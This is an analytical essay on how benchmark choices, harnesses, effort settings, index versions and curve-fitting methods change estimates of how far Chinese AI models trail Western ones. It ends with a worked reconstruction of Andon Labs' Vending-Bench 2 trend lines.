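On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code. Moonshot took Fable 5's 88.0% from Artificial Analysis, which uses a general-purpose harness called Terminus 2. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* reports 85.0% for K3 in that harness. K3 therefore goes from 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 to 3 points behind when both models use Terminus 2. Part of that change could be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks.

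Elsewhere the harness made little difference. K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a minimal harness. On Moonshot's in-house test, it did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Kimi Code. But a harness that drops K3's earlier reasoning would handicap it, because K3 was trained with that reasoning in its context. Moonshot tells developers to send the reasoning back to the model at every turn.

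Testers can run every model in the same harness, which isolates the effect of the model, or run each model in its best harness, which is closer to what customers use. Either method is fine if it is applied to both Chinese and Western models. Moonshot tried to use the best harness for each model on Terminal-Bench by taking each rival's best published score, but for the Claude models that score came from a general-purpose harness.

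Hardware can also affect scores. On PostTrainBench, where agents train other models, Moonshot ran K3, Sol and Fable 5 on Nvidia's H20 chips but took Opus 4.8's score from official runs on the faster H100. This probably puts K3 at a disadvantage against Opus 4.8.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model writes for itself before it answers. K3 launched with only the maximum setting. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) asked K3 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it used 13,241 tokens for reasoning and 3,417 for the answer. Moonshot later added a low setting, so we can see how much the score depends on effort. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3*, with the average cost per task in brackets.

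| Basis of comparison | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at maximum effort | 44 ($2.00) | 53 ($7.63) | 9 |
| Both at low effort | 30 ($1.15) | 47 ($2.37) | 17 |
| Closest in cost | 44 ($2.00, maximum effort) | 47 ($2.37, low effort) | 3 |

The same two models can be 3, 9 or 17 points apart, depending on the effort settings compared. Most charts compare both at maximum effort, which is sensible for showing the best that each side can do. K3 gains 14 points between low and maximum effort, while Fable 5.1 gains only six. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Grok 4.3* reports that K3 writes about seven times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low (161 million against 22 million). A chart that used each model's lowest effort setting would make K3 look far worse.

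Cost per task is a better basis for comparison than token counts, because models divide text into tokens differently. Willison's pelican prompt is 10 tokens for OpenAI's models and 25 for Fable 5. However, a company can sell a model at a large profit or at a loss, so prices are more useful for deciding what to buy than for estimating how much computing power a model needs.

Speed affects the score whenever a test has a time limit. In the same comparison, K3 generates 42 tokens a second at maximum effort and Fable 5.1 generates 67. Over an hour of uninterrupted generation, that is about 151,000 tokens for K3 and 241,000 for Fable 5.1. A model on a slow server can therefore lose points on a long test even if every step it takes is right.

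### Running a model twice

A cheap model can afford more attempts. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this that Chinese open models can match the time horizons of the best Western models if they simply run twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

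r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, so it appears to match a model that succeeds half the time on its first try. The post applied this calculation to METR's older data, which included two Chinese models. In most of the pairings it compared, two attempts were enough for the weaker model to match the stronger one. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success level.

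However, 30% is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also has a 30% success rate, and running it again doesn't raise that rate. Extra attempts only help on tasks that a model solves some of the time.

GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50%, and the formula predicts 75% with two attempts. The true figure would be 58%, because a second attempt helps only on the mixed tasks.

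A commenter raised the same objection, and the post's author went back to METR's success rates for individual tasks. On tasks that take people more than an hour, Kimi K2 almost always failed beyond a certain point, while the Western models sometimes succeeded. The author conceded that the method was flawed but still expected repeated attempts to help on tasks that both models can do. That is reasonable, though the gap is smaller on those tasks.

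The joint government assessment of K3 is a cleaner test because it repeated a single task. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. At 10% per attempt, K3 would need nine attempts for a 60% chance of at least one success and twelve for a 70% chance. One success in ten is very weak evidence, and K3's true rate could be below 1% or above 40%, but two attempts would probably not be enough to match the closed models' single-attempt rates.

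Someone also has to pick the right attempt. A benchmark's scoring program determines which of two answers passed, but a user often can't tell, and choosing at random brings the success rate back down to p. Running twice is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check, as with code that has good tests, and the post limits its claim to such work. It's much less useful for a market analysis, and a real vending machine business can't run the same year twice and keep the better result.

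The cost argument has also weakened. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that K3 cost $0.94 per task on the index in July, compared with $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Running K3 twice therefore cost $1.88 per task, which is more than running either of the other models once.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score repeated attempts, and a chart should not mix scores that follow different rules. If a model has an independent 80% chance of success on each of five attempts, its expected score is 80% when the attempts are averaged, 99.97% when one success is enough, and 33% when all five must succeed. Artificial Analysis generally averages over attempts, so that repeats reduce noise without giving the model extra chances, but one of its data analysis tests requires five successes out of five.

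### Index versions

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026 and 44 on the September version. The model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones. The American models' scores fell as well.

| Model | Version 4.1 (July) | Version 4.3 (September) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
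| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

K3's gap to Fable 5 doubled from three points in July to six in September. Rounding can't explain this, since the unrounded gap was at most four points in July and at least five in September. The gap to Sol went from two points to three, which rounding could explain.

The change in Terminal-Bench versions is probably a large part of the reason. On version 2.1, Moonshot reports 88.3% for K3 and 88.8% for Sol. On version 4.0, K3 scores 12.6%, while Artificial Analysis reports 39.9% for Sol. Version 2.1 was too easy to show a difference between the two models. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so the new difference lowers K3's index score by 2.7 points relative to Sol's, though K3 made up some of that on other tests. The September gap is therefore better evidence about the frontier than the July gap, but it isn't evidence that K3 fell further behind over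 the summer.

The serious mistake is to mix scores from different versions on one chart. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 in September, nine points above K3 on the same version. Next to K3's July score of 57, they would look four points worse. Mixing versions can also hide Chinese progress. On the version Artificial Analysis used in October, Moonshot gained 11 points, from 44 for K3 to 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Next to K3's July score, that 55 would look like a decline.

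Small updates to a benchmark also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade some answers and updated one of the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the changes raised one model's score by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the July gap between K3 and Fable 5. On the updated test, which covers banking customer service, K3 scored 33.4% in Moonshot's July table and now scores 46.0%.

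A new scoring rule can greatly change a result. On a set of legal tasks, K3 met 94.6% of the individual criteria. It scores 5.3% under a later version of the test, which requires a piece of work to meet every criterion and gives it zero for any serious fabrication.

Artificial Analysis reruns many older models on each new version, so chart-makers can usually keep a chart consistent by taking all the scores from one version and recording the date, as Raschka does in an online gallery of language models. This is harder now that Artificial Analysis has moved to version 5.0.1, on which K3 scores 17 at low effort. Plotting that score beside the July figure would show K3 losing 40 points in less than five months.

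### A checklist for two points on one chart

- One tester ran both models, or the chart marks which scores come from developers.
- The benchmark, its version and its scoring rule are the same for both.
- The tester treated refusals and fallbacks in a way that fits the question, and reported how many there were.
- An open-weight model ran through its maker's API or on a server that matches the official weights.
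- Both models used the same harness, or each used its own best one.
- Both ran at maximum effort, or at about the same cost per task.
- Both had the same time limit and number of attempts, and nobody kept only the best attempt for one of them.

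## Converting scores into a gap in months

On a progression chart, the vertical distance between the two lines is the gap in points and the horizontal distance is the gap in months. Most claims about how far China trails use months because, unlike points, they mean the same thing on every benchmark. The gap in points can shrink while the gap in months stays the same or even grows.

### Why points and months disagree

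Suppose the Chinese line repeats the Western line exactly, L months later. If S(t) is the best Western score at time t, the gap in points is:

G(t) = S(t) − S(t − L)

Because L is constant, any change in G comes from the shape of S. If scores rise in a straight line by b points a month, G is always b × L. If scores double every d months, G is S(t) × (1 − 2^(−L/d)), which grows in proportion to the leading score. If scores follow an S-curve, G grows at first and then shrinks as the leading score levels off near 100%.

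The table shows all three cases with a constant six-month lag. Each cell gives the leading score, the trailing score and the gap between them.

| Score | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index that rises 14 points a year | 150, 143 (gap 7) | 157, 150 (7) | 164, 157 (7) | 171, 164 (7) |
| Time horizon that doubles every 6 months | 8 h, 4 h (gap 4 h) | 16 h, 8 h (8 h) | 32 h, 16 h (16 h) | 64 h, 32 h (32 h) |
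| Percentage whose odds quadruple every 6 months | 50%, 20% (gap 30) | 80%, 50% (30) | 94%, 80% (14) | 98%, 94% (4) |

After 18 months, the trailing group seems to have almost caught up on the percentage score, although it is still 6 months behind. If it had scored 90% at that point, it would have been only 8.5 percentage points behind, but its lag would have grown from 6 months to 8.5 months. The reverse happens with time horizons, where the gap would grow from 4 hours to about 24 even if a group cut its lag from 6 months to 4.

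News reports often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind on top benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% in May. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) puts the gap in March between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric. Such percentages depend on where a scale's zero is, and the ECI's zero is arbitrary. In July, Kimi K3 was 5% below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index (57 against 60) and only 2.8% below it on the ECI, by scaling01's estimates (155.5 against 160), even though K3's lag in months was about three times as long on the ECI.

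A new version of a benchmark can abruptly change the gap in points. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October 2026, Artificial Analysis said that releasing the model's weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, on which K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 12 points.

A lag in months is less sensitive to such changes if it is measured from the first Western model with an equal or higher score. This method depends only on the order of the models, so stretching the scale does not affect it. But version 5 changed the order, moving K3.1 Pro from two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon to four points behind it.

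### From points to months

When a score rises linearly, the gap in months is the gap in points divided by the leading group's monthly gain. At a gain of 14 points a year on the ECI, a 7-point gap is six months.

Time horizons need a logarithm, because they grow by doubling:

gap in months = doubling time × log2(leading horizon / trailing horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two models' horizons. A 24-hour horizon is two doublings longer than a 6-hour one, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the gap is about 7.2 months. The same formula works for percentage scores if we replace the horizons with the odds of success and use the doubling time of those odds.

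The growth rate should come from the period in which the leading group rose from the lower score to the higher one. With METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the gap between 6 hours and 24 hours would be 14 months, nearly twice as long.

The rate used to convert points into months matters more when progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's finding, from a study of Anthropic, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). If the ECI frontier sped up from 14 points a year to 28, a constant six-month lag would grow from 7 points to 14, while a constant 7-point gap would shrink from six months to three.

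The conversions for the two scales agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes 4.3 months, the same as the 131-day doubling time METR reported in January 2026. The match may not last, since Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with the ECI.

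Uncertainty in the scores makes the gap in months uncertain too. Suppose a Chinese model had a time horizon of exactly 6 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 12. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the Chinese model would be 3.6 months behind. But Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the Chinese model could be anywhere from half a month ahead to more than a year behind.

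Errors shared by both models still largely cancel out when we calculate the gap. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28% and the other's by 47%, the gap between them would change by only 0.7 months.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leading group first reached the trailing group's current score. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing group will need to reach the leading group's current score. "The gap" usually means the backward-looking one.

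The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both groups improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader scores 160 and has been gaining 14 points a year, while the trailing group scores 153. The backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap is also six months if the trailing group gains 14 points a year, but it is four months if the group gains 21 and a full year if it gains 7. The backward-looking gap is calculated from past results, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast. Neither gap is the time until the trailing group catches up, because the leader keeps improving.

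A backward-looking gap also leaves out any progress the leader has made since it passed the trailing group's score. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Fable 5 was already at 60, but the gap would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 80. A gap in months should therefore be reported alongside the gap in points.

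Some studies measure the same kind of lag from fixed milestones. SemiAnalysis measures how long it takes for an open model to beat a given closed model on a set of agent benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, although the two closed models were released only 17 days apart. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 score thresholds on 17 benchmarks as milestones. It plots each threshold at the date when an open model first crossed it.

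Both methods leave out milestones that the trailing group has yet to reach. If a closed model passed a threshold a year ago and no open model has passed it since, the lag is already more than 12 months, but the chart has no point for it. The most recent part of the chart can therefore understate the lag.

### Three ways to measure the backward-looking gap

A Chinese model's score usually falls between two successive Western record scores rather than matching one exactly, so chart-makers have to decide which date to count from.

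Analysts can set limits on a Chinese model's lag by using the Western models that score just above and just below it. Suppose a Chinese model scores 152 on 1 July, and the Western line had a model at 150 on 1 January and its next one, at 156, on 1 April. The lag is three months counting from the higher-scoring Western model and six counting from the lower-scoring one. The higher-scoring model gives the date on which a Western model with at least the Chinese model's score was first available. Counting from that date tends to understate the lag, because a Western laboratory could probably have reached 152 before it reached 156.

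Interpolation assumes steady progress between the neighbours. If the Chinese score is s, and the neighbours scored s_A and s_B on dates t_A and t_B, the estimated date on which the Western line passed s is:

t* = t_A + (t_B − t_A) × (s − s_A) / (s_B − s_A)

Here 152 is a third of the way from 150 to 156, so t* is about 1 February and the lag is five months. Interpolation gives a single number, but no laboratory released a model with a score of 152 on that date.

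Chart-makers can also fit a smooth curve to each group and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. For straight lines, this is the vertical distance divided by the slope of the Western line. Because the Chinese curve is fitted to the whole group of Chinese models, a single strong release moves it only a little, so the fitted gap can be much longer than the newest model's own lag.

scaling01 prefers fitted curves because they treat both sides alike, reflect the longer trend and show how quickly the gap is changing. The drawbacks are that the answer depends on the type of curve and that a smooth curve hides sudden changes in trend. scaling01 sees one or two such changes in the past five years, with the first reasoning models in late 2024 and perhaps with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The essay sensibly reports the neighbours as well, in case Kimi K3 was the start of another.

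### Kimi K3 by every method

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3's neighbours were Fable 5, launched 37 days before it, and Opus 4.8, launched 49 days before it. On the ECI, they were two much older models from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. scaling01 calculated these backward-looking gaps, in months:

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| From the neighbour above | 1.22 (Fable 5) | 4.37 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
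| Interpolated | 1.48 | 5.27 |
| From the neighbour below | 1.61 (Opus 4.8) | 5.29 (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Between fitted curves | 2.89 | 6.08 |

Estimates of how far behind the same model was on the same day therefore range from five weeks to six months. The choice of index accounts for most of that range. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI adds between three and four months whichever method is used, while switching methods on the same index changes the gap by at most 1.7 months.

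The fitted curves give the longest gap on both indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, that gap is nearly twice the interpolated one, probably because K3 scored well above the trend of earlier Chinese models. scaling01 leaves open whether K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. The 2.89-month figure therefore describes Chinese laboratories in general better than it describes K3.

On the ECI, the interpolated gap is almost the same as the gap from the neighbour below, because K3 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. A slightly lower score would have given K3 a different pair of neighbours and a longer lag. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that interval is 3.7 months wide, more than twice the largest difference between the methods.

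scaling01 had first estimated K3's ECI by converting its Artificial Analysis score, which gave 158.3. That would have made the gap about 2.4 months shorter. The direct estimate is the better one because it uses K3's results on ECI benchmarks, but the two decimal places in the table suggest far more precision than the data have.

Public statements about K3 used the short end of the range. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", from a conventional estimate of six to eight months. The Artificial Analysis index supports this for K3 itself, with a gap of five to seven weeks, but the ECI does not.

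A backward-looking gap runs from the first Western model to reach K3's score. On the Artificial Analysis index that was Fable 5, which reached it a month before GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also scored above K3 but came out only seven days before it, so measuring from Sol would wrongly shorten the gap to a week.

The two indexes also give different results for other models. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of open-weight lags using the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index, and the result differed noticeably. In the original chart, the lag shrank sharply at the end. According to the post, that chart may not have allowed for the index's upper limit. But stretching the whole index to correct for the limit would not change the order of the models, so it would not change any lag found by matching scores. The difference more likely comes from which benchmarks each index includes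 and how it combines them.

K3's gap is roughly one to three months on the Artificial Analysis index and four to six months on the ECI. The shorter range is more relevant to everyday agent work and the longer one to general capability.

### Lag at release and lag today

The backward-looking gap also depends on the measurement date. A model's score stays the same after release, so its lag grows by one day every day.

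Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, separates the lag at release from the lag today. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which the company launched in October 2026 to track capability on one continuous scale. Like the ECI, it relies on item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. This is the neighbour-above method, so his figures are at the short end of the possible range.

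By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. The most recent model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

On 3 December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by 29 days since its weights came out on 4 November. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Its lag was therefore about three months longer than that of K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one.

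The top closed model that day was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368, which is 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. It came out after K3.1 Pro and did not affect the 93 days, which are counted from Fable 5.1.

Moonshot AI needed at most 64 days to bring K3.1 Pro to the American model's level. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it did so "within 93 days", but that count includes 29 days after the weights were already public.

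The first day of access is another possible starting point. K3 was available from 16 July, but Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers could not yet run or modify it themselves. Lv (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's API on 23 October, 12 days before its weights came out. The table applies each starting point to Raschka's dates for the matching closed models.

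| Days behind | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At first access | 84 | 52 |
| At publication of the weights | 95 | 64 |
| On 3 December 2026 | 224 | 93 |

The date the weights were published is the right one for studying what anyone can download and modify. For comparing Chinese and Western laboratories, the date of first access is better, because closed Western models are dated that way too. Dating a Chinese model from its weights and a Western one from its API adds 11 or 12 days to the Chinese lag and leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max.

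Even counting from first access, K3 was 84 days behind on the Progress Index but only 37 days behind on the Intelligence Index. Both indexes come from Artificial Analysis, so the lag can differ between indexes from the same tester.

Lags at release also understate how far behind a group is on a typical day. Counting from first access, K3 was 84 days behind when it launched and 182 days behind on 22 October, the day before K3.1 Pro replaced it as Moonshot's best model. Moonshot's lag averaged about 133 days between the two launches, then dropped to 52 days when K3.1 Pro came out. A chart of lags at release would show only the 84-day and 52-day figures.

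This may help explain an apparent mismatch in Epoch AI's figures, which put the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. If the four months is an average of lags at release, it leaves out how much the lag grows between releases. The 8 points may also include the leader's recent progress, which a backward-looking lag doesn't count.

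Dating models from the end of training could change the gap far more than choosing between API and weights release dates. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also estimates that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Claude Mythos finished training, if that training ended in mid-February 2026. If Fable 5's capabilities date from the end of that training, K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index rises from 37 days to 151, minus the time Moonshot held K3 before launching it. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing at American labs could add about a month to the true gap.

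## A worked case: the Vending-Bench 2 trend lines

In February 2026, a chart on Andon Labs' website projected that Chinese models would catch up with Western ones on Vending-Bench 2 around June. Each group's trend is a straight line fitted to its best result to date over time. The chart shows the lag between the two lines in days and the month in which they should meet. The June forecast was wrong, and the Chinese line used to make it was fitted to so few models that it can be recalculated by hand.

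### The benchmark

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to negotiate and order, and moves delivered goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for its spot, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 page.

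The original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), tested whether models that handle short tasks well can stay coherent over a very long run of them. Version 2 made the business harder to run, for example by letting trusted wholesalers go bankrupt, but gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders. It also simplified the scoring. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so stock left in the machine is worth nothing.

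The agent can see only a small part of its history at any time. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an automated summary of Andon Labs' page from the spring, gives the limit as 69,000 tokens, after which the harness trims the transcript. A model with a million-token context window therefore gets little benefit from it here.

The headline score is the arithmetic mean of the final balances from five runs, so one lucky run can raise it a lot. For example, five runs that end with $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $20,000 would have an arithmetic mean of $8,000 but a geometric mean of about $6,000. Andon Labs' leaderboard offers both, but the arithmetic mean is the usual figure.

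The score has no ceiling, because an agent could in principle sell very expensive goods, such as $500 tungsten cubes. Andon Labs estimates that a "good" strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. This assumes the agent studies sales for 60 days, then stocks the best products and earns $206 a day for the remaining 305 days, which comes to $62,830. The estimate is a calculation rather than a human player's result. The best model in February 2026 earned 13% of that estimate, and the best in September earned 25%.

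### Three charts and three crossing dates

The crossing date moved by 16 months between February and September.

| Chart | Western slope per month (R²) | Chinese slope per month (R²) | Chinese lag | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $693 (0.97) | $1,398 (0.99) | not recorded | around June 2026 |
| Early May 2026 | $693 (0.97) | $1,004 (0.95) | 141 days | February 2027 |
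| 23 September 2026 | $822 (0.95) | $1,047 (0.98) | 111 days | October 2027 |

Only the Chinese line changed between the first two charts, and the change seems to have come from a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The leaderboard in the spring summary marks GLM-5.1 as new and does not list Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April and would have set a Western record. GLM-5.1 scored $5,634, a Chinese record but well below the February trend, and it pushed the crossing back by eight months.

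Between May and September the lag fell by 30 days while the crossing moved another eight months away. The two figures are compatible, because the time to a crossing depends on the difference between the slopes as well as on the size of the gap:

months to crossing = lag in months × Western slope / (Chinese slope − Western slope)

Multiplying the lag by the Western slope gives the distance between the lines in dollars, and the denominator is the amount by which that distance shrinks each month. In the May chart, the lag was 141 days, or 4.6 months, so the lines were about $3,200 apart. That distance was shrinking by $311 a month, so the lines would meet 10.3 months after GLM-5.1 came out in early April, which is mid-February 2027. In the September chart, the lines were closer, at $3,000 apart, but the distance was shrinking by only $225 a month, so they would take more than 13 months to meet.

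The September forecast is fragile for the same reason. The lines would take 17 months to meet if the Chinese slope were 5% lower, at $995, and 11 months if it were 5% higher.

### Rebuilding the first Chinese line

The February line seems to be based on three models: DeepSeek-V3.2 ($1,034, released on 1 December 2025), GLM-4.7 ($2,377, 22 December) and GLM-5 ($4,432, 11 February 2026). This reconstruction matches both published figures, but Andon Labs may have calculated the line differently.

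Counting days from 1 December, the models fall on days 0, 21 and 72. The average day is 31 and the average score is $2,614. Least squares picks the line with the smallest total squared error, and its slope is:

slope = Σ(day − 31)(score − 2,614) / Σ(day − 31)²

The numerator is 125,888 and the denominator is 2,742, so the slope is $45.91 a day, or $1,398 a month. R² is 0.987, which rounds to the published 0.99.

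An R² of 0.99 is very weak evidence when the line is fitted to only three points. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. With two points it is always 1, because a line can pass through both, so only the third point can lower it. The points on a running best must also rise, and any three rising scores on these dates would give an R² of at least 0.53. Three scores drawn at random from a bell curve and sorted from lowest to highest would give an R² that rounds to 0.99 or higher nearly a quarter of the time.

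A confidence interval is more informative. The line misses the three scores by $157, $222 and $65, which gives the slope a standard error of $162 a month. With many data points, a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors either way. Estimating a slope and an intercept from three points leaves only one degree of freedom, so here the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval runs from about −$670 to +$3,460 a month. Within that range, the Chinese line could fall, never catch the Western line, or catch it within weeks.

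The three models gave some reason in February to suspect that the best Chinese scores were rising faster than the Western ones. A less demanding 80% interval for the Chinese slope runs from about $900 to $1,900, entirely above the Western slope of $693. But the evidence was too weak to date the crossing. Even if the Western line were exactly right, that 80% interval would put the crossing anywhere from the spring of 2026 to the summer of 2027.

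The same method accounts for the later charts, although the result depends on release dates. With GLM-5.1 dated 7 April, the slope drops to about $1,080, compared with the published $1,004. With GLM-5.1 dated 16 April and its successor GLM-5.2 dated 16 June, the reconstruction matches both later charts almost exactly:

| Models in the fit | Published slope (R²) | Reconstructed slope (R²) | 95% interval |
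|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | $1,398 (0.99) | $1,398 (0.99) | −$670 to $3,460 |
| The same and GLM-5.1 | $1,004 (0.95) | $1,005 (0.95) | $280 to $1,740 |
| The same and GLM-5.2 | $1,047 (0.98) | $1,047 (0.98) | $760 to $1,340 |

The April and June dates are guesses that happen to fit, so the matching slopes alone are weak evidence. The R² values also match, which makes it likely that these are the right models. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, reports that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 on 13 June, to subscribers of its coding plan. Andon Labs may have counted from a later, wider release.

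With five models, the interval is narrow enough to rule out a flat Chinese line, but not to establish whether the Chinese line is steeper than the Western one. The Western slope of $822 falls inside the last interval in the table. Dating GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to 7 April and 13 June changes that interval to $840 to $1,330, which puts the Western slope just outside it. The Western slope also has its own error. The lines can be forecast to cross only if the Chinese line is steeper, and that was still borderline after nine months of data.

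Four of the five models on the "Chinese" line come from Z.ai, so the line mostly tracks one company's progress. The first model on it is from DeepSeek. Kimi K3, whose release led commentators in July to talk of a gap of weeks, was not in the top ten in September.

### What happened in June

On the reconstructed February trend line, a Chinese model released on 13 June would have scored about $10,100, but GLM-5.2 scored $8,314. The Western line was, if anything, too low, because Opus 4.7 had already reached $10,937 in April. So the predicted June crossing failed to occur mainly because the Chinese line was too steep.

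GLM-5.2's second-place finish was still impressive. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz found it surprising and said people should be more curious about what makes a model do well on this test. GLM-5.2 barely beat third-place Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored $8,018 in February.

The table shows the best score in each group on five dates.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best Western model | Gap |
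|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, $1,034 | Gemini 3 Pro, $5,478 | $4,444 |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5, $4,432 | Claude Opus 4.6, $8,018 | $3,586 |
| 16 April 2026 | GLM-5.1, $5,634 | Claude Opus 4.7, $10,937 | $5,303 |
| 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2, $8,314 | Claude Opus 4.7, $10,937 | $2,623 |
| 23 September 2026 | GLM-5.2, $8,314 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | $7,201 |

From February to June the gap narrowed by $963, or about $240 a month, compared with the $705 a month implied by the February trend lines. It then nearly tripled by September, leaving China further behind than in February. Whether China appears to have been catching up or falling behind since February therefore depends on the end date chosen. The gap jumps whenever either side releases a record-breaking model, and five dates are too few to average out the jumps.

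Opus 4.7's $2,623 lead over GLM-5.2 could also be due to chance, depending on what the reported margins mean. Andon Labs gives ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7 and ±$1,084 for GLM-5.2. If these are standard errors, the lead is only 1.6 times its own standard error and could be due to chance. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the lead is 3.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be. In either case, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are too close to say which model is second.

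GLM-5.2 was released 58 days after Opus 4.7, the first model on the leaderboard with a higher score. Interpolating between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 gives a lag of 121 days, because GLM-5.2 scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6. By 23 September, no Chinese model had set a new record, and the lag measured from Opus 4.7 had grown to 160 days.

Andon Labs' chart put the gap at 111 days in September because it compares the fitted lines, which keep rising even when nobody releases a better model. Extended to 23 September, the reconstructed Chinese line reaches about $11,600, some $3,300 more than any Chinese model on the leaderboard had earned. GLM-5.3 had come out since June, but it earned $8,164, slightly less than GLM-5.2, so it was not included in the fit. Three months without a record should count as evidence of a slower trend, but a line fitted only to records doesn't reflect it.

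### Why Claude Opus 4.8 did so badly

Western models have had setbacks too, and the chart hides them in the same way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

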